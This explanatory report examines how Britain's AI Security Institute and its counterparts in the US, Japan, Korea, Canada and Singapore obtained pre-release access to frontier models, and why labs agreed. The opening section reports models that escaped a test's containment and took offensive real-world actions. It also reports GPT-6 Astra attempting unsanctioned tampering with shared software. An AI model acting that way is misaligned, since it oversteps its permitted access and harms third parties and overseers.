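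The incident was embarrassing for AISI, which publishes advice on containing AI agents. Willison (2026), a software developer who blogs about AI, introduced the news with "It happened again" and stressed that the safety filters had been off. AISI declined interview requests, according to Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*. However, it found the problem itself, published a technical report within about a week and said it would ask METR for an independent review. Another evaluator, the private testing company Irregular, disclosed in *Addressing Recent Incidents* that models had taken offensive actions in the real world during its tests after it mistakenly left internet access open.

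The labs don't seem to have lost confidence in AISI. OpenAI thanked it for its handling of the incident and said it looked forward to working together further. But OpenAI had reported incidents of its own and could hardly criticize AISI harshly, so its later conduct is better evidence than its thanks. On 12 October, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, confirmed in the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) that AISI was evaluating the latest generation of models. Washington's hold on AISI's access in September makes the timing hard to interpret, but AISI was testing new models again once the hold ended.

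The accident also gave AISI unusually direct experience of behaviour that a lab needs to know about before it releases an agent. By 28 September AISI had run simulations in which OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra made unsanctioned attempts to tamper with software that other people rely on, more often than earlier OpenAI models did. In October it published an analysis of why Mythos 5 had behaved as it did.

### How small can a useful institute be?

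The New York Times reported that the American institute, CAISI, was due to receive about $10 million in 2026. That is roughly an eighth of AISI's yearly budget, which is itself only about 0.01% of Anthropic's expected valuation. Comparing a yearly budget with a company's valuation gives only a sense of scale, since a valuation doesn't measure yearly spending. Still, both institutes are tiny beside a frontier lab, and no institute will outspend a lab on testing.

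There may be no single minimum size. AISI had begun pre-deployment testing by February 2024, when it was still a small team that had hired 23 researchers since October. CAISI's budget is a fraction of AISI's, and OpenAI credits it with useful work too. However, CAISI belongs to the government that controls American companies' exports, an advantage no foreign institute can copy. A lab would therefore have good reason to cooperate with CAISI even if the tests taught the lab very little.

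The kind of test determines how big an institute must be before a lab gains from working with it. A few very good people can find a flaw in a model's safeguards in hours, and a specialist who knows a particular language or threat may see something that a much larger team in San Francisco would miss. But on the assumptions above, testing one model on a single set of week-long cyber tasks could cost half of CAISI's yearly budget.

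Security also costs much the same for a small institute as for a large one. After July 2026, a lab that lends out a model with its filters switched off has good reason to ask who will monitor the agents and how quickly those people can stop a test. AISI needed several of its teams and help from the NCSC to improve its own monitoring and its ability to stop tests. An institute with a dozen staff would probably do better to specialise in safeguards, or in languages and local risks that the labs know little about, and leave the largest cyber tests to a partner that can contain them.

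## Why did US labs let a foreign government test unreleased models?

No British law required American companies to show AISI anything, and testing could cost them money. Matt Clifford, Sunak's representative for the Bletchley Park summit, told MPs a week after it that each month of testing is a month in which customers don't have the product. He expected OpenAI to feel strong pressure to release its next model early because it now had serious rivals. Even so, according to his evidence in the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Governance of artificial intelligence (AI)* (2023), the three leading frontier labs had agreed over the summer to give models to the taskforce that became AISI.

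### What the companies promised at Bletchley Park

The wider promise came on the summit's second day, 2 November 2023. In the UK government's *World leaders, top AI companies set out plan for safety testing*, Sunak called it a "historic agreement" to test models before and after release. Clifford was more specific, telling MPs that nine developers had agreed to work with governments, including national security staff, to test their next generation of models for the most extreme risks before releasing them.

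The published text is weaker. In the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), the leaders and companies "recognised the importance" of collaborating on tests. The text gives governments a role in seeing that outside evaluations take place for models "developed within their countries", but it places no matching duty on the companies. It contains no deadline, list of models or promise to admit any particular institute. On that wording, the American government would oversee tests of American models, and Britain would help as a friendly government with relevant skills. A lab could have admitted only the US institute and still kept to the text.

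Clifford told the committee that the promise was "not a law" and that in theory the companies could "walk away from it tomorrow". The practical terms were in separate access agreements, which the government was still negotiating with three labs. He described these as very complex because they raised commercial, security and intellectual property questions. The companies had already agreed not to use AISI's test questions in future models. The government had not asked for the models' weights, because it wanted to test each model in the form that the public would get.

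### A slow start

AISI said in February 2024 that it had begun testing models before release. That month the Financial Times reported, according to China Daily, that the companies wanted to know how long the tests would take and what would happen if AISI found a fault. People close to the companies pointed out that the companies had no legal obligation to change or delay a product, and urged AISI to work faster. The government replied that it expected developers to act on any risks before launch, according to MSPoweruser's *Tech giants like Microsoft, OpenAI want clearer rules for AI models*. Google DeepMind confirmed that it was working with AISI, while OpenAI and Meta declined to comment.

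In the House of Commons on 17 April, Greg Clark, who chaired the committee that had questioned Clifford, asked the science secretary, Michelle Donelan, whether AISI had received the models that developers were about to release. She said it was testing models before and after deployment, but she refused to say which ones because the information was commercially sensitive (Parallel Parliament's *Oral Answers to Questions* (2024)).

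Politico reported that spring that AISI had been unable to get some developers' models before release. In May, Clark's committee wrote that this, if true, would undermine AISI's mission, and asked the government to name any developer that had refused and to publish its reasons. Computer Weekly's *Next UK government must be prepared to legislate on AI, say MPs* reported that the science department did not respond when a reporter asked whether it had tested all the models it expected to receive.

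Donelan and Politico could both have been right, if some labs were sharing models and others were not. The complaint also relied on a stronger promise than the companies had published. In the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *We must fundamentally change the way we think about Artificial Intelligence*, Clark said the summit had produced an agreement that developers "would submit new models to the AI Safety Institute". That is close to what Sunak and Clifford had described, but the Bletchley statement does not include that commitment. A lab still arguing over its access contract in April 2024 was falling short of the prime minister's version of the deal more than of its own commitments.

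The delay did not last. AISI tested 16 models in its first year, including one from OpenAI, according to *UK AI Safety Institute tests 16 models in first year*, a report for the news service MLex (Hersey, 2024). Officials didn't say how many of the 16 they had tested before release.

The British and American governments signed an agreement on 1 April 2024. AISI announced that the two institutes would "share model access", but the UK government's official summary, *Collaboration on the safety of AI* (2024), describes more limited plans. The institutes intended to carry out "at least one joint testing exercise on a publicly accessible model" and to share information as far as their laws and contracts allowed. Because sharing was subject to contracts, a lab that gave one institute access to a model could still forbid it to pass the model on.

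Later that year, the institutes went further than the summary by jointly testing Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 before deployment. A joint test is probably easier for an American lab to accept, because its own government takes part and the lab can deal with both institutes at once. But AISI had begun pre-deployment testing about two months before the two governments signed their agreement, so the agreement cannot explain how AISI first got access.

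### What the companies later signed

Anthropic was the first large lab to sign a public memorandum with the British government, in February 2025. *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and Anthropic on AI opportunities* (2025) is mostly about using AI in public services. OpenAI followed in July, and *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and OpenAI on AI opportunities* (2025) covers AI adoption and data centres before security. *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind on AI opportunities* (2025) came in December and has the most definite wording on models.

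Microsoft made its agreement directly with AISI on 5 May 2026. Two short announcements describe its terms: AISI's *Partnering with Microsoft to strengthen frontier AI safety* and Microsoft's *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation*.

| Agreement | Wording on testing | Does it bind? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Bletchley statement, November 2023 | Governments should see that outsiders test models "developed within their countries" | No |
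| UK and US, April 2024 | One joint test or more on a "publicly accessible model" | The summary lists only what the institutes "intend" to do |
| Anthropic, February 2025 | The parties will "continue their research collaboration" through AISI | No |
| OpenAI, July 2025 | Joint work on risks "may include expanding the existing partnership" with AISI | No |
| Google DeepMind, December 2025 | AISI gets "priority technical access to its frontier models" | No; it runs for 36 months |
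| Microsoft, May 2026 | Research on "methods for evaluating high-risk capabilities" and on safeguards | Neither announcement addresses this |

Only Google DeepMind promised AISI access to models in these texts, and the "priority" access it promised doesn't necessarily mean access before release. Beaumont wrote at the end of 2025 that the memoranda with Anthropic, OpenAI and the Canadian company Cohere all include commitments to work with AISI. That is a generous reading of the OpenAI memorandum, in which the company commits to cooperate with the government on risks but states only that AISI "may" be part of that work.

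The US government got clearer terms than the British. On the day Microsoft announced its British agreement, CAISI signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that provide for evaluation before public release and say developers may supply models with their safeguards reduced or removed (Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing* (2026)). Microsoft said that its American and British agreements both included work to test its frontier models. But when Microsoft and AISI described the British agreement, they wrote about research methods and did not mention unreleased models.

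AISI's access may have been stronger than the vague British memoranda suggest. AISI had tested unreleased models from Anthropic and OpenAI before either company signed a memorandum, and it described its research agreement with Google DeepMind as building on existing model tests (the AI Security Institute's *Deepening our partnership with Google DeepMind*). All three memoranda state that they do not affect any binding agreements between the parties. This may be routine legal caution, but it leaves room for separate contracts of the kind Clifford described. If such contracts exist, they determine what a lab must hand over and when, which the memoranda barely address.

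### Which labs gave access, and how early

The government has declined to say which companies give AISI their models before release. A parliamentary question in January 2026 assumed that Google DeepMind had done so with Gemini 3 and asked whether OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta had done the same with their latest models. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, replied that the government did not give a "running commentary" on the models it tests or has access to (Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026)). The record up to August 2026 therefore depends on what AISI and the companies have chosen to publish.

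| Developer | Public evidence of tests before release | What remains unclear |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet (2024); a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5 (2025); Mythos Preview (2026) | How long AISI had each model |
| OpenAI | o1 (2024) | Whether AISI had GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which it tested in 2026, before their release |
| Google DeepMind | The company's statement that AISI has tested its most capable models since November 2023 | Which models, and how early; the government did not confirm the claim about Gemini 3 |
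| Microsoft | None for a named model | What the May 2026 agreement has led to |
| xAI | None | Whether AISI has any access; the company's 2026 agreement is with CAISI |
| Meta | None | Whether the company acted on its promise at Bletchley |
| Chinese developers | None | Whether any of them has ever offered |

The public evidence of early access is fullest for Anthropic. AISI described the Opus 4.5 model it tested as a "pre-release snapshot", meaning a version saved before launch. AISI probably also had Mythos Preview before the announcement, because it published results only six days afterward, less time than it planned for even its lightest tests and a report. There is little other public evidence on timing, and not enough to tell whether a typical lab gives AISI three days or three weeks of pre-release access.

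The blanks for xAI and Meta don't establish that either company refused to share its models with AISI. Neither company appears in the headlines and summaries of AISI's blog. But those headlines don't name any Gemini model either, and Google DeepMind says that AISI has tested its best models for years, so a lab can evidently share models without AISI announcing it. Both xAI and Meta took part in the Bletchley statement and said they would cooperate, but that isn't enough to assume that they do.

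Clifford told MPs that the organisers had never meant to include China in the testing agreement, because Chinese and Western AI companies served separate markets and the governments did not cooperate on security. AISI has since tested Chinese open-weight models, which it can do without an agreement, and in July 2026 it and CAISI reported that another Chinese model, Kimi K3, trailed the leading closed American models at hacking. The British government learns from such tests what Chinese models can do, but AISI has no chance to suggest changes before release.

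Google DeepMind is also a special case because its headquarters are in London. The Bletchley wording about models developed within a country arguably gave Britain a direct claim on Google DeepMind that it did not have on Anthropic or OpenAI. Google DeepMind was the only company named as a partner in the opening lines of the UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*, and it confirmed its work with AISI in February 2024, when OpenAI would not comment. However, the legal party to the 2025 memorandum is its parent company, Google LLC of California. Google DeepMind's cooperation shows that a government can get access to a lab on its own soil, even a foreign-owned one, but it is much weaker evidence of why a company in San Francisco would agree.

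### Sorting out the motives

Companies' own explanations are of limited help. Microsoft wrote that tests for national security risks depend on expertise "uniquely held" by bodies such as AISI and CAISI, and that testing builds public trust. Google DeepMind's staff described outside partnerships as an important part of the company's safety strategy (Isaac and Larter (2025), in *Deepening our partnership with the UK AI Security Institute*). Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, welcomed AISI in 2023, saying governments need to be able to measure and monitor what models can do. These statements may well be sincere, but they all make the company look responsible. A company that hoped to head off a law or win a contract would be unlikely to announce it, so the lack of such statements doesn't show that companies had no such motives.

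Comparing the labs doesn't do much to explain why they agreed to testing either. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all dealt with the British government early, signed memoranda that cover public services, and present themselves as careful developers. xAI and Meta might provide a contrast, but AISI's access to their models is unknown. Comparing different points between 2023 and 2026 is a better test, because AISI's skills and the threat of legislation both changed over that time.

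Labs may have let AISI test their models because they wanted free expert testing. If so, they should have become more willing as AISI became more skilled, and they should have most wanted tests related to biological weapons and hacking, where governments have knowledge that companies lack. The later record fits this well. OpenAI and Anthropic both worked with AISI to test their safeguards against biological misuse, and AISI's best-known published tests are about hacking. British officials said in 2024 that labs had come forward because AISI was "world leading", though they were praising their own institute.

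Expertise better explains why labs kept coming back than why they first agreed. When the three labs agreed to share models in the summer of 2023, the science department had only just begun to hire AI researchers and had no record of good tests. The labs might have expected useful help from Britain's intelligence agencies, but the Financial Times story suggests that early in 2024 they still saw the tests mainly as a possible source of delay.

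**Avoiding legislation** fits the beginning much better as a motive. In December 2023 an MP asked Donelan whether the government would introduce an AI bill. She said it would not in that session, and listed the "landmark agreement" on pre-deployment testing among the things the government was doing instead (Science, Innovation and Technology Committee). Voluntary testing gave ministers a reason to wait, which helped the companies whether or not they had planned it. Two years later, MLex still interpreted the labs' enthusiasm for voluntary tests as part of an effort to avoid strict British and American rules (Hersey 2025, *AI giants are shying from safety pledges and pushing voluntary model testing*).

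Labs continued to give access as the threat of a British law receded, which suggests that fear of legislation was not their main motive. In November 2024 Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, said he would legislate within a year, and one aim of the bill was to make the testing promises compulsory (TechRepublic, *Fears Grow Over Delay of UK AI Safety Bill*). The government still promised AI legislation in July 2025 (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2025). But in April 2026, when asked about compulsory safety assessments for dangerous systems, Narayan answered that most AI should be regulated at the point of use (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). AISI published its results on Mythos Preview that month, and Microsoft signed its agreement a week after Narayan's answer.

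The simple version of the theory, in which companies gave Britain models to stop it passing a law, does not explain why labs kept cooperating after 2025. They might have feared rules elsewhere or expected the British bill to return. A lab that already allowed tests might even have welcomed a law that forced its rivals to spend the same time on them.

Labs may have wanted public legitimacy, since a government test lets a company tell customers and politicians that somebody independent has examined its product. This motive could have applied from the start, because Sunak's summit offered publicity before AISI had any expertise to offer. It could also remain after the threat of a law fades. But labs that wanted only publicity should have preferred tests that AISI would announce, and by the end of 2025 AISI had tested more than 30 models and published separate reports on only a few of them. A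 company can still get some publicity from a private test by mentioning it in its system card, but the large number of tests without a public report suggests that labs wanted something else as well.

The memoranda make it natural to suspect that the labs allowed testing to win contracts and goodwill. OpenAI (2025) presented its agreement as a way to deliver growth, and Anthropic wrote about using Claude to improve public services. Google planned to explore a "Gemini for Government" offer, and Google DeepMind (2025) described a planning tool built on Gemini that officials were already trying out. Engadget's *OpenAI is getting closer with the UK government* suggested that regulators who depend on a company's tools may be more inclined to favour it.

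The order of events counts against a direct exchange, because AISI tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 in 2024, before Anthropic and OpenAI signed their memoranda. Google's text also states that taking part will neither help nor harm it in future competitions for contracts. But a company can hope for business without a written bargain, and a reputation for being helpful may be worth more than any one contract. Microsoft has sold software to the British government for decades but made its testing agreement only in 2026. That is some evidence against this motive, although Microsoft had long relied on OpenAI's models and had fewer of its own for AISI to test.

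Personal ties and nearby offices may have made the labs more willing to let AISI test their models. OpenAI opened its first office outside the United States in London in 2023, and by July 2025 it had more than 100 staff there, according to TechMarketView's *OpenAI and UK Gov sign new strategic partnership* (2025). Several of AISI's leaders also came from the labs, whose managers are more likely to trust a tester they have worked with. But a London office is clearly not enough, since Meta has had a large one for years and there is no public record of it giving AISI early access. AISI also decided it needed to be nearer the American labs, and in May 2024 it announced an office in San Francisco.

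**The labs' own safety policies.** The leading companies published their safety policies before Bletchley at Donelan's request. In May 2024, 16 companies signed commitments in Seoul to assess their models' risks throughout development and use. These pledges make it embarrassing to refuse all outside testing, but a lab could meet them by using its own staff or a private testing firm, without giving a British institute the model. A company's policy is also a poor explanation for its decision to admit AISI, because the executives who make that decision can write it into the policy.

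### What the record supports

The timing suggests that the labs' motives changed. In 2023 they promised access to a government that could offer them political goodwill, a prominent summit and a chance to avoid legislation, but very little testing. By 2026 a British law had become less likely, yet the labs were still sharing models. By then AISI was one of the few outside bodies able to run demanding tests of hacking and biological risks. The most likely reason the labs continued is that they found the tests useful, though public legitimacy is almost as likely.

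Those two motives are very hard to separate, because a tester who finds real flaws also gives a more credible endorsement. Separating them would require knowing whether labs give AISI as much time and access for tests that will never be made public as for those they can publicise, and only the labs and the government know that. The influence of personal ties is just as hard to isolate, since AISI hired its leaders from some of the same companies whose models it most wanted to test.

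The labs also had Washington's approval for most of this period, so they could admit British testers without defying their own government. Gina Raimondo, the US commerce secretary, said at Bletchley that the two countries' institutes would work "in lockstep". The Trump administration later backed cooperation between AISI and CAISI in a technology agreement with Britain, the White House's *Memorandum of Understanding Between the Government of the United States of America*. Washington's approval can't explain why Anthropic has a fuller public record than Meta, but the labs' willingness was not enough without it, as AISI discovered when the White House asked the labs to hold back new models in September 2026.

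## What did Japan, Korea, Canada and Singapore build, and what access did they get?

Japan and South Korea both have safety agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic, but neither country's institute is known to have tested an American model before its release. There is no public record of early access for the Canadian, Singaporean or Australian institutes either. All five institutes mostly write guidance, support research and test models that anyone can already use. Japanese and Korean authorities did get powerful American models for cyber defence in 2026, but through finance ministers and cyber security agencies.

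Japan's institute has 31 staff and Britain's AISI has about 200, according to *AISI機能強化の方向性（案）* (Cabinet Office of Japan, 2026), a draft plan for strengthening the Japanese institute. Britain's AISI is also the only body in the table with documented early access to models. Britain's AI minister said in October 2026 that it would keep this access, according to Japan Today's *UK retains early access to test latest US AI models*.

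| Institute | Start | Host body | Budget | Staff | Dealings with US labs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| United Kingdom (for reference) | November 2023 | Science department, then the UK Cabinet Office | £66 million a year | About 200 | Tests before release for several labs |
| Japan | February 2024 | IPA, a public IT agency | ¥380 million (fiscal 2024) and ¥8.8 billion (fiscal 2025), both supplementary | 31, some of them shared | Memoranda with Anthropic and OpenAI; no early access documented |
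| South Korea | November 2024 | ETRI, a state research laboratory | Unclear | Unclear | Memoranda with OpenAI and Anthropic; no early access by August 2026 |
| Canada | November 2024 | Innovation ministry | C$50 million over five years | Unclear | No early access documented |
| Singapore | May 2024 | Nanyang Technological University | S$50 million for the research centre it grew from | Unclear | No early access documented |
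| Australia | Announced November 2025 | Industry department | A$29.9 million | Unclear | No early access documented |

The budgets are hard to compare because they cover different periods, and Singapore's funded a centre that existed before its institute. Of the known budgets, only Japan's latest is close to AISI's annual funding.

### Japan: thirty people and twelve ministries

Prime Minister Fumio Kishida ordered the creation of Japan's AI Safety Institute in December 2023, a month after the Bletchley Park summit. It opened the following February inside the Information-technology Promotion Agency (IPA), now the Innovation Platform Agency. Twelve ministries and agencies take part, along with five public research and technology bodies (Japan AI Safety Institute, 2026). A council led by Japan's Cabinet Office sets policy, and a steering committee under the institute's director approves projects.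 The director, Akiko Murakami, is a former IBM researcher and is also group chief data officer at the insurer Sompo Holdings.

This structure gives a small office contacts across the Japanese government but also slows the office down. The Japan AI Safety Institute's *National Status Report on AI Safety in Japan 2025* (2026) describes the institute as a "virtual organization" whose members work under different rules for handling information. The institute wrote that its many layers of governance made it hard to respond quickly, and that civil service pay made it hard to recruit. These conditions would complicate a pre-deployment test, because a body that shares staff and computer systems with other organisations would find it harder to limit who knows about a model.

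The mandate of Japan's institute is to help the government with research on evaluation methods and standards, to act as the country's hub for AI safety, and to work with foreign counterparts. Its two best-known publications are guides for companies, one on what to evaluate in an AI system and the other on red teaming. It has also published guides on data quality, responding to AI incidents and creating the post of chief AI officer. It and the industry ministry run the study group behind Japan's AI Guidelines for Business. Its staff also help write international standards, including one on how to check that an AI system meets a set of requirements.

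A company choosing an AI product for a hospital or a factory may well find this more useful than a test of whether a model can attack a network. More than 30 organisations have joined the institute's working groups on subjects such as robotics and healthcare. But the link to a frontier lab is indirect, because a standard would affect OpenAI only if enough customers refused to buy from companies that did not meet it.

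Japan's Cabinet Office wrote in April 2026 that the country's AI safety institute lacked the resources to build its own evaluation tools or to evaluate models itself. The institute relied on the work of Japan's national laboratories but did not direct it. One of them, the National Institute of Informatics, prepared data for making Japanese-language models safer, which the institute shared abroad under its own name. NEC and other contractors built a tool that automatically checks a model for harmful answers, and the institute published that under its own name too. The institute did not analyze models for hidden backdoors or deliberate malfunctions. The office blamed shortages of staff and money, and concluded that the institute had produced only guides for companies.

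The assessment is somewhat harsh, since the institute had also taken part in international tests and publicly released its evaluation software. But a government office had little reason to exaggerate the weakness of its own country's institute, except perhaps to win it a larger budget.

### The expansion

Japan's government gave its AI safety institute ¥8.8 billion in the supplementary budget for fiscal 2025, 23 times the ¥380 million of the year before. At the exchange rate used in the Cabinet Office's plan, that is about £44 million, up from £2 million. The money also has to pay for work outside the institute, including robot safety research at a national laboratory. A Cabinet Office sheet on a related project shows funds passing through the institute to private contractors, which is intended to increase private investment in AI. A supplementary budget is also a poor basis for hiring permanent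 staff, and in April officials were still working out how to provide stable funding.

Politicians had set much higher goals in December 2025. A committee of the governing Liberal Democratic Party wanted AI developers worldwide to entrust the institute with evaluating frontier models before announcing or releasing them. It asked for 60 staff quickly and for salaries above civil service rates. On the same day, Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi called for an institute of 200 people, on a par with Britain's. According to a presentation by the Japan AI Safety Institute, the cabinet approved an AI Basic Plan four days later, in which it used the British institute's size as a benchmark and promised to double the Japanese institute's staff at once.

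The April plan is more modest, with a road map that reaches 60 staff in fiscal 2026 and 100 by fiscal 2028, half of what the prime minister had asked for. The institute was hiring researchers, and the government also asked ministries to lend it 13 officials for a year or two. Five would work on matters such as industry-specific guidelines and certification, and three on security. The others would handle administration, foreign contacts and a survey of how people misuse AI. Under the plan, the institute would build a test environment before running its own evaluations, including tests of whether models help people make chemical or biological weapons.

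More staff would solve only part of the problem. AISI began testing unreleased models with a smaller research team than Japan plans to have in 2028, but it had few competitors for the labs' attention at the time.

### What Japan's agreements with the labs contain

The Japan AI Safety Institute signed a memorandum with Anthropic on 29 October 2025. According to its announcement, *米Anthropic社とMOCを締結しました。* (2025), the two sides agreed to exchange information and good practice on how companies can evaluate AI models, and to keep discussing where the technology is going. The announcement of its OpenAI memorandum, *米OpenAI社とMOCを締結しました。* (2026), states an even weaker aim, to "explore opportunities for cooperation" on evaluation, benchmarks and cyber security. Neither announcement mentions access to a model, before or after release.

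Both sides seem to have wanted more from the Anthropic agreement than an exchange of information. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, visited Takaichi on the day of the agreement. She thanked him for working with the institute, helping the government use AI and supporting start-ups, and said she hoped for further investment, such as a development base in Japan. For Anthropic, the agreement was an easy way to please a government in an important market. It gave the institute at least a contact at a lab, and the April plan shows that officials hoped to build on it by testing new products from the companies that had signed memoranda.

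### How Japan got Mythos

Japan got access to Mythos without using either memorandum. On 22 May 2026 the finance minister, Satsuki Katayama, said US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had told her of plans to give Japan's government and companies access within two weeks. The Nation (Thailand)'s *Japan to receive early access to Claude Mythos AI model from Anthropic* (2026) dates their conversation to 12 May. By 5 June the government and some financial institutions had access, according to Asia News Network's *Japan given access to Anthropic’s Mythos to boost cyber defence* (2026).

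This access was "early" only in that the public still could not use Mythos. AISI had published its test results in April, and Japan received the model about two months after Anthropic announced it. The access also served a different purpose from AISI's testing. A bank can use Mythos to find weaknesses in its own systems before an attacker does, but it has no particular reason to study the model's safeguards, and Anthropic has no reason to ask the bank whether to release the model. According to the minister, the US government had planned the access, which means that Japan's standing with the Treasury mattered more than its skill at testing.

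The institute did get a part in Japan's response. Project YATA-Shield, a government-wide package for dealing with AI that finds software flaws, includes technical support from the institute, as well as closer work with foreign agencies and large technology companies. The Ministry of Health, Labour and Welfare summarizes the package in *対策パッケージ(Project YATA-Shield)及び関係機関への注意喚起*. The institute's support is useful because a regional hospital is unlikely to know what to do with a warning about Mythos. But it is advice to people who might be attacked, and the lab that made the model can ignore it.

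In June, Japan's government published a draft revision of its December AI Basic Plan, which had concentrated on building up the country's own institute. The government promised closer cooperation with foreign government agencies and AI developers on risks such as misuse, and had models like Mythos in mind, according to Japan Herald's *Japan to enhance global cooperation on AI risks*. The revision put more weight on relationships with those who already had the models or knew how to test them.

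### Japan's requests in November 2026

After a wave of data breaches, Takaichi's government announced an emergency package worth ¥10 billion ($63 million) on 6 November. According to ABC News' *Japan announces emergency cybersecurity package following a wave of attacks* (2026), the industry ministry would assemble a team of experts by the end of the month to use AI to find weaknesses. The team would work with technology companies and with advanced AI developers from friendly countries.

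iTnews' *Japan to seek early access to software vulnerability data* reports that the government also planned to ask American AI companies for early information about vulnerabilities, which is different from asking for a model. When a lab's model finds a flaw in widely used software, the lab would normally tell the software's maker and wait for a fix before telling others. A government that hears about the flaw during that wait can protect its most important systems, for example by disconnecting them or watching them more closely.

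A lab can share the unfixed software flaws its model has found without handing over the model, and the government doesn't have to test the model itself. But a list of unfixed flaws is almost as dangerous as the tool that found them, and a leak would put every user of the software at risk. Japan would therefore have to convince the labs that it can keep information secret, which is also a condition of pre-deployment access.

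Google partly met Japan's wishes that month. It offered government agencies, financial institutions and operators of critical infrastructure early access to Gemini 4 Carbon for Cyber, a version of its model with stronger cybersecurity skills, and to CodeMender, a tool that finds and repairs flaws in code (Telecompaper's *Google offers Japan early access to AI cyber defence tools*). Google was presenting these tools to prospective customers, so the offer is stronger evidence that Japan is an attractive market than that the Japanese institute has standing with the company.

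Japan is also preparing to rely less on voluntary cooperation from AI providers. On 27 November a government panel outlined an amendment to the AI law that would require providers of advanced AI to take measures against cyberattacks, as *Japan to Revise AI Law to Introduce Penalties* (2026) reports.

### Korea: 42 models, all of them already released

South Korea's institute opened in November 2024 in Pangyo, a technology district south of Seoul. It is part of the Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute (ETRI), a state laboratory, so it has ready access to engineers. Its first director, Kim Myung-joo, promised to develop ways of assessing and preventing AI risks, and to help Korean companies deal with risks that hold them back in world markets. On the opening day, 24 companies, universities and research bodies joined a consortium to work with the institute, according to Asia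 Business Daily's *Global Solidarity and Public-Private Cooperation Hub*.

By August 2026, Korea's institute had evaluated 42 Korean and foreign models, including tests of their ability to carry out cyberattacks. The science ministry told Money Today that the institute had tested none of them before release (*Can't verify safety before launch?*, 2026). Korea had no legal or institutional channel for receiving models early, and the ministry did not answer when the newspaper asked whether it would create one.

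The Korean institute has assessed at least as many models as AISI, which assessed 30 between 2023 and 2025. The count is a poor measure of influence, because the Korean testers saw each model only after its release and would need the company's help to switch off a closed model's safeguards. If they find a serious flaw, the company can still fix it, but users will already have had the flawed version.

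The ministry preferred to stress that very few governments had evaluated commercial models and published the results. By its count, Britain had done so only in two joint projects with the United States, and Japan, Singapore, the EU, Canada, France and Australia had never done so. Korea had published results for Kanana, a model from the Korean internet company Kakao. The claim about Britain is wrong, because AISI had published its own report on Mythos Preview in April. The ministry was also defending its institute against an awkward question, but its count is still some evidence that the other newer institutes were not publishing tests of named commercial models.

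Kanana may be a better example of what the institute can achieve than any American model. Its developer, Kakao, is a Korean company with a reputation to protect at home and a government that could regulate it, so a bad result from a state laboratory would matter to it a great deal. Canada is in a similar position with Cohere, as are other middle powers with their own developers. None of these companies makes the models that worry governments most, but an institute can use their models to learn how to run tests and report problems to a developer.

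### Korea's agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic

In June 2026 the Korean government signed a memorandum with Anthropic that comes closer to testing than either of Japan's. DigitalToday (2026) reported that the institute and the company agreed to cooperate on safety evaluations of models and autonomous agents. Their plans include red-teaming agents and checking how people might misuse a model in Korean. Anthropic had opened an office in South Korea the day before the announcement, and an Anthropic executive called the country one of the company's most important markets in the region.

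OpenAI signed with the institute itself that month. According to The Korea Times (2026), South Korea was the fourth country to make such an agreement with the company, after the United States, Britain and Japan. The two sides will share evaluation methods for high-risk fields and technical information for building tests suited to Korean language and society. DigitalToday reported that they had not yet settled the specific tasks or a timetable. In August the ministry said there had been no tests before release, so neither agreement had produced early access within its first two months.

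Korean-language testing is the most promising thing the Korean institute can offer. A model might refuse to help with a fraud in English but comply with the same request in Korean slang. AISI's testers might never notice, and a lab with few Korean speakers might not either. Korean testers could find the problem quickly and explain why an insult or a joke means something different in Korea. OpenAI and Anthropic both included Korean-language work in their agreements, which suggests they see some value in it, though it also helps them sell their products in Korea.

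Like Japan, South Korea handled cyber defence separately from its safety institute. In May 2026 it joined GTAC, OpenAI's consultative group on cyber security for governments, which gives members access to the company's latest high-performance models. DigitalToday reported that the Korea Internet and Security Agency handles the practical work, and that the ministry was still asking OpenAI at that time to start working with the safety institute. The government was also trying to join Project Glasswing, the group of organisations to which Anthropic gave Mythos, according to Asia Business Daily's *Korea Becomes Third Country Globally to Join OpenAI GTAC*. OpenAI therefore offered its advanced models to a Korean security agency before it had signed any agreement with the institute responsible for testing them.

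The division makes some sense, because a security agency knows which networks need protecting and already handles secret information. But this arrangement leaves the institute in a weak position, because the Korean officials who use the newest models every day, and who might notice something strange about them, work for a different organisation with a different purpose.

### Canada: grants and a shared research fund

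The Canadian government opened its institute in November 2024 with C$50 million for five years. That is about C$10 million a year, less than a tenth of AISI's budget. The innovation ministry divides the money between government-chosen projects at the National Research Council, a government laboratory, and grants to academics from CIFAR, a research organisation that coordinates Canada's national AI strategy.

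Research grants suit Canada because Montreal, Toronto and Edmonton have had leading AI research groups for decades. A grant to a professor who already has a laboratory and students buys more research than the same money would if the government had to start from nothing. But grants are a poor way to get access to unreleased models. A frontier lab wants to share such a model with a small number of vetted people who will keep what they learn confidential, while academics want to publish, and their students come from many countries and often move on to companies.

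The Canadian institute has instead joined AISI in funding research. In July 2025 the two announced the Alignment Project, an international fund for research on keeping advanced AI under control and in line with human values. Japan's Cabinet Office puts the fund at about ¥3 billion, or £15 million at the exchange rate it used. The Cabinet Office also groups Canada with Singapore and South Korea as countries that produce practical guidance and draw on their research communities, while Britain and the United States build testing capacity inside government.

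Canada's share in the fund gives it some say over which problems researchers work on. If that research produces a better way to control models and companies adopt it, Canada could affect the labs more than it would through an occasional test. This influence would be slow, and hard to trace because companies can use published ideas without telling the Canadian government. There is no public record of a US lab giving the Canadian institute a model before release.

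### Singapore: languages and finished products

In May 2024 Singapore's government gave the role of safety institute to an existing research centre, the Digital Trust Centre at Nanyang Technological University, which it had set up two years earlier with S$50 million. The institute works closely with the Infocomm Media Development Authority, the government agency responsible for the digital economy.

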